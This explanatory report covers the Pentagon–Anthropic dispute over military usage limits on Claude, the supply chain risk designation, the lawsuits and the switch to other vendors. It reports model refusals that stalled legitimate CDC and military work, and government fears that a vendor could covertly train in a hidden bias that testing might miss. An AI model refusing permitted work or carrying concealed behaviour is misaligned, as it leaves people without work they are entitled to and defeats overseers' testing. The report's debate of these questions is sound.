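# Disputes between defense buyers and AI vendors over limits on use

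## How AI vendors limit military use, and what buyers ask for instead

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from the same companies that sell them to the public. Vendors, the companies that develop these models and supply them directly or through another contractor, often attach usage restrictions, terms that forbid a customer to use the model for a named purpose. Since the fall of 2025, the US defense department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since that September) has pressed vendors to replace those restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's own policy forbids.

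Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. One forbids lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. The other forbids mass surveillance of Americans. After talks broke down in February 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August but lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists its request for a rehearing in the appeals court as still open in November 2026.

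The lawsuits produced an unusually detailed public account of how a commercial model works inside a military network. The fullest version is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued on August 27, 2026.

### Training, filters and contracts

A vendor can limit use at three points, and they differ in who holds control once the model has left the vendor's hands.

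Vendors can first limit military use during training. A developer trains a model on a vast body of text, then adjusts it to follow human intentions and values more reliably, a process called alignment. Part of that adjustment teaches the model to decline certain requests. This behavior is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so a copy on an isolated military server declines much the same requests as an identical copy in a commercial data center. If the vendor has no access to that server, it cannot add or remove refusals, and a customer who dislikes the behavior has to ask for a different version.

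The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into this problem in 2025, when the general commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to enable the work. The court found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly. Still, the episode shows that a refusal can stop legitimate government work without anyone deciding to stop it.

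Filters and monitoring are separate safeguards that operate while the model runs. They watch for activity the vendor considers harmful, and some can intervene. Control over them depends mostly on who runs the computers. On a vendor's online service, the vendor operates the filters, reads the alerts and can close an account. On a customer's closed network, the vendor learns only what the customer chooses to pass on.

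A contract term binds people and organizations without changing the software. The customer promises not to do certain things, and if it breaks that promise, the vendor can complain, end the contract or sue, but only if it finds out. The promise still applies after delivery, when the vendor relies on the customer to comply.

### What Anthropic can and cannot do with Claude Gov

Anthropic builds versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Claude Gov has all three kinds of limit, though two are much weaker than in the commercial product.

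Anthropic trained its Claude Gov models to refuse less. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, the company wrote that they are less likely to turn down work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. It also wrote that it had built them using direct feedback from national security agencies, which wanted better handling of classified material, more skill in critical languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data.

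Monitoring is even more limited. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot intervene or affect how the model behaves.

The remaining limit is Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the version for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

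If an analyst on a classified network asked Claude Gov to build profiles of a hundred thousand Americans from purchased data, the model might decline or comply, depending on its training. The monitor would log a score, which would stay inside the government's system. Anthropic's usage policy would very likely forbid this use, but the company would not know it had happened unless someone told it.

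Anthropic also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model already in service, as the court accepted. A deployed model is static, meaning it does not change or degrade on its own. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the appeals case, denies that the company has any back door or remote kill switch. These facts come largely from Anthropic's own sworn declarations, but they carry weight because the government, which had every reason to contradict them, put no evidence against them into the California record.

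To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. The new model reflects whatever the company decided during training, about refusals or anything else. Anthropic concedes in its brief that it can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon, but only before operational deployment.

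The government is concerned that Anthropic could affect how a model works both before and after delivery. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, listed ways it could do so in a declaration. Anthropic replied that its engineers work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its oversight. The concern about changes before delivery is harder to dismiss. Government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", regardless of the contract's terms.

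Testing is the main safeguard against that. Before a new Claude model is used in operations, cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. Evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behavior with that of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work. The court noted that the government had never explained why such testing would miss a hidden bias.

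Part of a possible explanation appears in Anthropic's complaint. A language model draws its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Evaluators can therefore test only a sample of a model's behavior, and they could miss a rare or narrowly triggered fault. That worry applies to every vendor, however. The government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

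### How a model reaches a classified network

Anthropic had help putting Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its role is limited to providing the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract and integrates other firms' products into what it delivers.

Before the company could support classified projects, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted it for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude also received federal cloud authorizations at the highest levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified data. The two usage restrictions were in force throughout, and the approving agencies did not treat them as a security problem.

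Anthropic's classified work came through partners. In November 2024 it announced that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. In outline, Anthropic trains a model, a cloud provider hosts it in an environment cleared for government data, the contractor connects it to the software that analysts and planners already use, and the Pentagon tests and approves the result. By March 2026, according to press reports cited in Anthropic's complaint, Claude was the only leading model running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

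Access through a contractor makes it harder to tell whose terms bind whom. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as one that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to. In the March 2026 memorandum that justified the supply chain finding, Michael likewise referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's existing contract with "our Prime contractor". The promise to Anthropic is therefore made first by the contractor, and how far the restriction reaches a military user depends on which terms are carried over into the contractor's separate contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic maintains that the Pentagon "operated subject to" the policy, with an addendum written for government customers, and that as far as it knows the Pentagon raised no objection when it began using Claude Gov.

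The arrangement gives a restriction some force even though Anthropic cannot see the prompts. A prime contractor that lets a customer ignore the policy risks breaching its own supply agreement and losing a model it has built into a product. To the buyer, this looks worse than an ordinary vendor's terms, because a company that may have no direct contract with the Pentagon for a system can still set conditions on its use. The arrangement also explains why the Pentagon asked for such a broad term in the fall of 2025. The proposed term would have let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors all use Claude "for all lawful uses", which would have removed the restriction at every level of the supply chain at once.

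### The July 2025 awards

Direct dealings between the Pentagon and the leading developers grew in the summer of 2025. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI had received its award earlier and that the other three joined the effort with the July announcement.

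A ceiling limits what the government may spend but doesn't commit it to spending that amount. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract that lets agencies buy experimental work outside most of the usual procurement rules. The company was to help the Pentagon identify uses for AI and eventually design a prototype service. The stated aim for all four firms was "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps. Albon (2025) noted at the time, in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the program would support.

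The awards supplemented the older route. In the same announcement, CDAO listed the platforms that already gave military staff access to language models, including an Army workspace powered by the firm Ask Sage and larger data systems with embedded models, such as Advana and Maven Smart System. Most users would access a vendor's model through someone else's product.

Having four suppliers under contract also gave the Pentagon alternatives. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used this in February 2026, when he told Anthropic's executives that he could choose from many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

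### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude during talks about putting it on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform for general staff. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this a rule for the whole department in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum to senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors (Department of War, 2026).

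Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made that a primary criterion for buying them. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. He also told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

The instruction on usage restrictions is a few lines on the fifth page, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

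Hegseth made no exception for small contracts, unclassified work or particular kinds of model. The phrase "through which" appears to cover prime contractors' agreements as well as direct purchases from developers, so a company that builds Claude or a rival model into a larger system would have to accept the clause too. Hegseth did not say explicitly whether officials must reopen contracts already in force, but according to Anthropic's complaint, the Pentagon had already demanded the term for all ongoing and future deployments of Claude.

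Hegseth did not include a draft of the clause in the text, which left its exact wording to the purchasing office and to negotiation. He also did not define "lawful" or name who would decide a disputed case.

The clause also covers only one of the three kinds of limit. It removes a restriction from the contract but doesn't change the model itself, so a vendor could sign it and still deliver a model that declines a lawful request. The 30-day target makes this more important, because a buyer that replaces its models so often gets the vendor's latest training decisions each time. Hegseth did address training in the same passage of the Department of War memorandum, where he barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. That rule concerns slanted answers, and it is not clear that it covers a model that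 declines a military task. His public remarks went further. In comments that reporters tied to the Anthropic talks, he said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", which describes a model's refusal at least as well as a contract term.

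## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", it had worked with Anthropic for about two years under the restrictions they later disputed. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic received its top-secret clearance during that period. In August 2025 the company agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to offer Claude Gov to civilian departments, Congress and the courts. The Pentagon's records contain no warning before March 2, 2026 of a supply chain risk from Anthropic.

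Most of this history comes from an August 2026 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and the government rejects her reading of its officials' motives. The dates, emails and directives she describes are more reliable, because neither side disputed them.

### The talks over GenAI.mil

The talks that began in the fall of 2025 narrowed to the two restrictions Anthropic would not drop, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Michael debated these restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language.

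Amodei based his argument mainly on what Claude could do reliably. In a detailed email on January 15, he explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails and wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. In one of his emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

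The two sides describe one early exchange differently. Michael later swore that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. In his March memorandum he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the proposed calls as an offer to relax that policy. Both descriptions could fit the same proposal, because exceptions by phone would loosen the restriction but still leave the company to decide, possibly during an operation, whether the military could go ahead.

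Michael's second grievance concerned a military operation. An Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had commented on Claude's use in the operation to a company that sells operational support software to the Pentagon. Michael took the comment as questioning whether that use was proper. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

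Meanwhile the disagreement became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official argued that there was a considerable gray area around what the two restrictions covered, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block an application. "Everything's on the table," the official said, including a complete break, although the Pentagon would first need "an orderly replacement".

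A day later, a single anonymous source told Axios that senior defense officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and had embraced the chance for a public fight (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Anthropic's spokesperson was still describing the conversations as productive, and the private emails remained courteous throughout.

### The deadline and the announcements

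Amodei and his head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on February 24. Heck's account of the meeting, which the government did not contest, has Hegseth praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calling Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not call the models unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. He did say that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon, and he ended with an ultimatum. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". (Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, gives the time as 5:01.)

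Hegseth said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. In that case, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic essential and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

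One of these threats implied that Claude was too risky for the military to keep using, and the other that it was too valuable to lose. Both could be true, since a military that depends heavily on a product has more reason to worry about who controls it. But Hegseth offered them as alternative penalties for the same refusal, which makes them look more like bargaining pressure than assessments of the product.

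In a public statement on February 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

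A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months and that the decision was final.

### The formal designation and one more draft

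Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, is dated Monday, March 2, after the announcement. In it he argued that Anthropic's terms, its conduct in the talks and its hostility in the press had made the company an unacceptable risk. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer recommended the designation on that basis. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter on March 4.

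On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei about the contract. He thanked Amodei for sending his last draft so quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was running out of time. The *Financial Times* reported the same day that Anthropic had reopened talks with the Pentagon, according to Hendrix's timeline.

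A deal on terms of use still seemed possible after the Pentagon had formally excluded the company. Government lawyers later argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had been punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Lin concluded instead that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have been close to signing. The email also fits a third explanation, that Michael still wanted the product and thought a contract could resolve the designation.

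No agreement followed, and it isn't clear why. On March 4 the news site The Information published what it described as an internal memorandum that Amodei had sent to staff on February 27, after the ban and as OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. He reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" and called much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging about it lies. The leak is unlikely to have helped, but it can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before.

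### What each order banned

Trump and Hegseth announced much broader bans than the Pentagon then formally imposed. Hegseth's letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law that Congress passed to protect the Pentagon's systems from attacks through the global technology supply chain. The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. It does not let him control other agencies' purchases or order every defense contractor to stop dealing with the supplier. Government lawyers told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the designation excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from "procurements involving national security systems".

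The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The company challenged that designation separately in the appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

| Order | Who had to comply | What it banned | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology and all future business with the company | Six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies; otherwise immediate |
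| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defense | None for contractors; Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Anthropic and companies supplying national security systems to the Pentagon | Anthropic products or services in procurements for those systems | None; Anthropic had 30 days to appeal |
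| FASCSA designation, notice on March 4 | Anthropic and companies in the Pentagon procurements it covers | Anthropic products or services in those procurements | None |
| Chief information officer's memorandum, March 5 | All parts of the Pentagon and, through their contracts, defense contractors | Anthropic products on any Pentagon system or network | 180 days |

Hegseth's post would have required a company that makes truck tires for the Army and uses Claude in its accounting office to choose between Anthropic and the military. The Section 3252 designation would not have covered that company, because its accounts are not part of a national security system. The Department of Agriculture had to stop using Claude under Trump's post but was also outside the designation. A firm that builds Claude into intelligence software for the Pentagon would have been subject to both Hegseth's post and the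 designation.

Anthropic disputed Hegseth's wider ban in a blog post the same Friday. It denied that he had the authority to restrict businesses that work with the company (McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

The March 5 memorandum was broader than Section 3252 in one respect, because the chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems, including ordinary office networks. The officer also wanted the ban written into all current and future contracts. But a customer does not need a security finding to stop using a product on its own computers. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, but objected to the further penalties.

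### How agencies and companies responded

Civilian agencies acted on the evening of the announcements and over the following days, mainly on the basis of Trump's post and before the Pentagon had completed any paperwork. GSA said it would suspend every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff received an internal message instructing them "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

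More agencies followed the next week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on March 2 that his department was ending all use of Anthropic products, and its staff lost access by the end of the week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on March 3. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for all users, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's model. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it was asking employees to work out what depended on the model and what could replace it.

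Not every agency complied. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and a few other bodies it had sued, and the court found that some agencies had taken only interim steps. Still, the disagreement over two military uses affected agencies that had no contract dispute with Anthropic, including those that regulate securities and look after veterans.

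Defense contractors began to review their dependence on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

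Anthropic made that estimate in a lawsuit in which it had to prove harm. The government responded with news reports of the company's growth in April and June. But a court had suspended the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what they would have cost the company.

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Judge Lin suspended the two announcements and the Section 3252 designation on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. The appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation and upheld it on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the September ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

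These rulings left civilian agencies free to buy from Anthropic again while the Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force. Lin's injunction would not have kept Claude in military systems anyway, because she stated that it did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers.

### Claude in the Iran war

The military kept using Claude after the ban, and by several accounts used it in combat operations. Hendrix lists a March 4 *Washington Post* report that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. According to McNamee's summary of the report, Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that draws on classified data to help the military find and prioritize targets in real time. Two sources told the *Post* that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

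The reporting relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the terms of the ban, since Trump and Hegseth had both given the Pentagon six months to switch. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that this meant the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. But a gradual phase-out has a military justification, because removing a working tool from a targeting system in the middle of a war could be more dangerous than leaving it in for a few months.

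The reported use doesn't show a breach of Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare either. According to Scientific American, Claude summarizes information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also insists that AI does not pick the targets. In a television interview in October, he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person could now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). These figures come from a company that sells the system, and they don't isolate any one model's contribution. If they are right, the planner has an average of about 14 seconds per strike, though a strike may also receive human attention outside planning.

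### The Mythos talks

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government became interested in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

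Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from about that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. If the reports were accurate, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting an Anthropic model while the department as a whole was excluding the company.

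The government gave the court no evidence explaining how these plans fit with its view of Anthropic as a security risk. The designations were based on distrust of the company, which would apply to Mythos too, even if scanning software for flaws exposes the military to less danger than running a targeting platform and an agency can test the results before acting on them.

Anthropic's relations with the rest of the administration were also strained. In June the government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick covered that episode, which was unrelated to the military usage restrictions. Judge Lin wrote in late August that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos.

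These talks concerned a different model and, at the White House level, different officials, and they did not settle the dispute with the Pentagon. In early September, Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had commented on its status, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration was not entirely aligned.

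### Replacing Claude

Removing Claude from classified systems was slow because other products had come to rely on it. Engineers had to detach each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. One specialist told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Operators who had learned how Claude tends to fail would also have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement.

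Some parts of the military acted early. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps program Project Dynamis, said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. The 180-day period in the chief information officer's memorandum would have ended on September 1, but Judge Lin's injunction had suspended the memorandum along with the rest of the Section 3252 designation.

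On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quoted him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". That is a sensible reason to add suppliers, since the best model changes often, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not remain one of them.

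Michael was pleased with the replacements. He said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he gave no test results. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That official was complaining about features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the remark isn't a fair comparison of models either.

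On August 31 the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform over which the dispute began (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). GenAI.mil is an unclassified service, so the announcement does not show how far the classified migration had gone.

Sankar gave the next public update on that migration on October 11. Asked about Anthropic's technology at the Pentagon, he replied, "It's already been replaced," and said the change had no operational impact. According to Stan, Sankar named xAI, OpenAI and Google as the new suppliers, along with models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar is well placed to know what runs in Maven, but he also has a commercial reason to call the switch painless, because Palantir sells customers the ability to change models.

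Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted that the military had ended its reliance on Claude. They cited press reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but those reports, from Fortune and Reuters, date from March, six months before Michael's 90 percent figure. Their broader argument holds up better. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, xAI and Google gives the Pentagon more choice of supplier, but it still depends on private companies for the technology.

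As of early December 2026, the Pentagon has very probably stopped using Claude in Maven and in nearly all of its other classified work. Whether the last tenth moved on schedule is less certain, because Michael's statement about it was a forecast and Sankar spoke only in general terms. The two sides have shown no public sign of resuming contract negotiations since Michael's email of March 4. When Michael discussed the dispute in September, he talked about the coming appeals ruling, not a deal.

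## The buyer's case: the government decides which lawful uses to make

Pentagon officials and their allies often summarize the case for an "any lawful use" clause by saying that no company may hold a veto over the military. That claim covers four separate arguments, about who answers for military decisions, whether commanders can rely on a tool, who settles disputes over unclear wording, and how one buyer can administer many vendors' rules. Evidence for one argument doesn't necessarily support the others.

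Few people outside the government have made this case in court. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the Washington appeals court, where more than a dozen groups supported Anthropic. That imbalance is weak evidence about the clause's merits, because someone can object to the Pentagon calling Anthropic a security risk and still support its request for the clause.

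### Who answers for military decisions

In his February 27 post, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people alone would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael accused Amodei of a "God complex" and objected to letting any private company decide what the military could do, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*.

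The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which funds them, questions their leaders and can change the law. If an operation kills the wrong people, or fails because the military lacked a tool, these officials have to explain it and may lose their jobs. A vendor's restriction gives some influence over military decisions to people the public cannot remove. This objection applies even if those people have good judgment. A vendor that opposed defending Taiwan could forbid the use of its model to plan that defense. Anyone who wants Anthropic's limits to bind the Pentagon would need to explain why that vendor's limits should not.

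O'Neill (2026), AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable cannot then claim a right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

But a seller can decline a use without giving the buyer orders. Anthropic declined to supply Claude for autonomous weapons but did not tell the Pentagon to stop developing them, and the Pentagon could use another vendor's model, write its own software or rely on people. Anthropic drew this distinction in a statement on March 5, writing that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Accountable officials had used Claude under those exceptions for about two years. They exercised their authority when they accepted the terms and again when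 they rejected them. Their accountability is therefore a reason to let the Pentagon walk away from a contract, but not a reason to make a company sell on the Pentagon's terms.

Defenders of the clause reply that once the military depends on a vendor's model, the vendor's refusal amounts to a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A buyer refused before a purchase can choose another bidder, but once staff have built their work around one model and taken it through security reviews, a refusal can leave them without a working tool for months. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this "withdrawal leverage". They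 point out that the possibility of losing access changes the two sides' bargaining power even if the supplier means no harm.

Anthropic had some leverage over the Pentagon, since replacing Claude in most classified work took about six months and losing it overnight would have disrupted that work. But nothing in the court records shows that Anthropic threatened to withdraw Claude. Amodei had offered to help with a transition, and the company had no technical way to switch off a deployed model.

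Anthropic's control was over the next version, which it could hold back or shape in training. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion in September, thought this mattered a great deal, because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the passage. The argument that the military depends on its vendor is persuasive while switching is slow, but it weakens once a substitute is running.

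### Whether commanders can rely on the tool

A commander can plan around a radio's short range because its users know the limit. Planning around a model is harder if it may decline a task for reasons its vendor chose and may revise, even if the vendor is neither hostile nor mistaken. Thayer argued that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or condition access can create an operational risk without any intent to sabotage. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, similarly summarizes the September ruling as meaning that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

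Katsas gave the fullest official version of this argument in his majority opinion. He stressed that Anthropic limits Claude through training as well as contracts. The company trains Claude to follow a constitution, a statement of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. He added that a later dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

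Michael had the same worry about contractors using Claude. On the All-In podcast in March, he said that if Claude had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people, he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons. He did not mind Boeing using it for commercial jets, according to Semafor. He seems to have feared bad advice as much as open refusal, and bad advice is harder for an engineer to notice.

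The concern is reasonable, but an "any lawful use" clause would do little to address it, because the clause doesn't change the model's training. In March, government lawyers told the California court that the Pentagon would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the clause, as Anthropic pointed out in its appeals brief. But they later argued that the company might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have made Claude dependable.

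The two positions are more consistent if the Pentagon treated a vendor's willingness to sign as evidence of how it would behave later. A company that accepts the buyer's authority in writing may be less likely to train a model against the buyer's wishes. Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms and done the damage in secret.

### Unclear wording and many sets of rules

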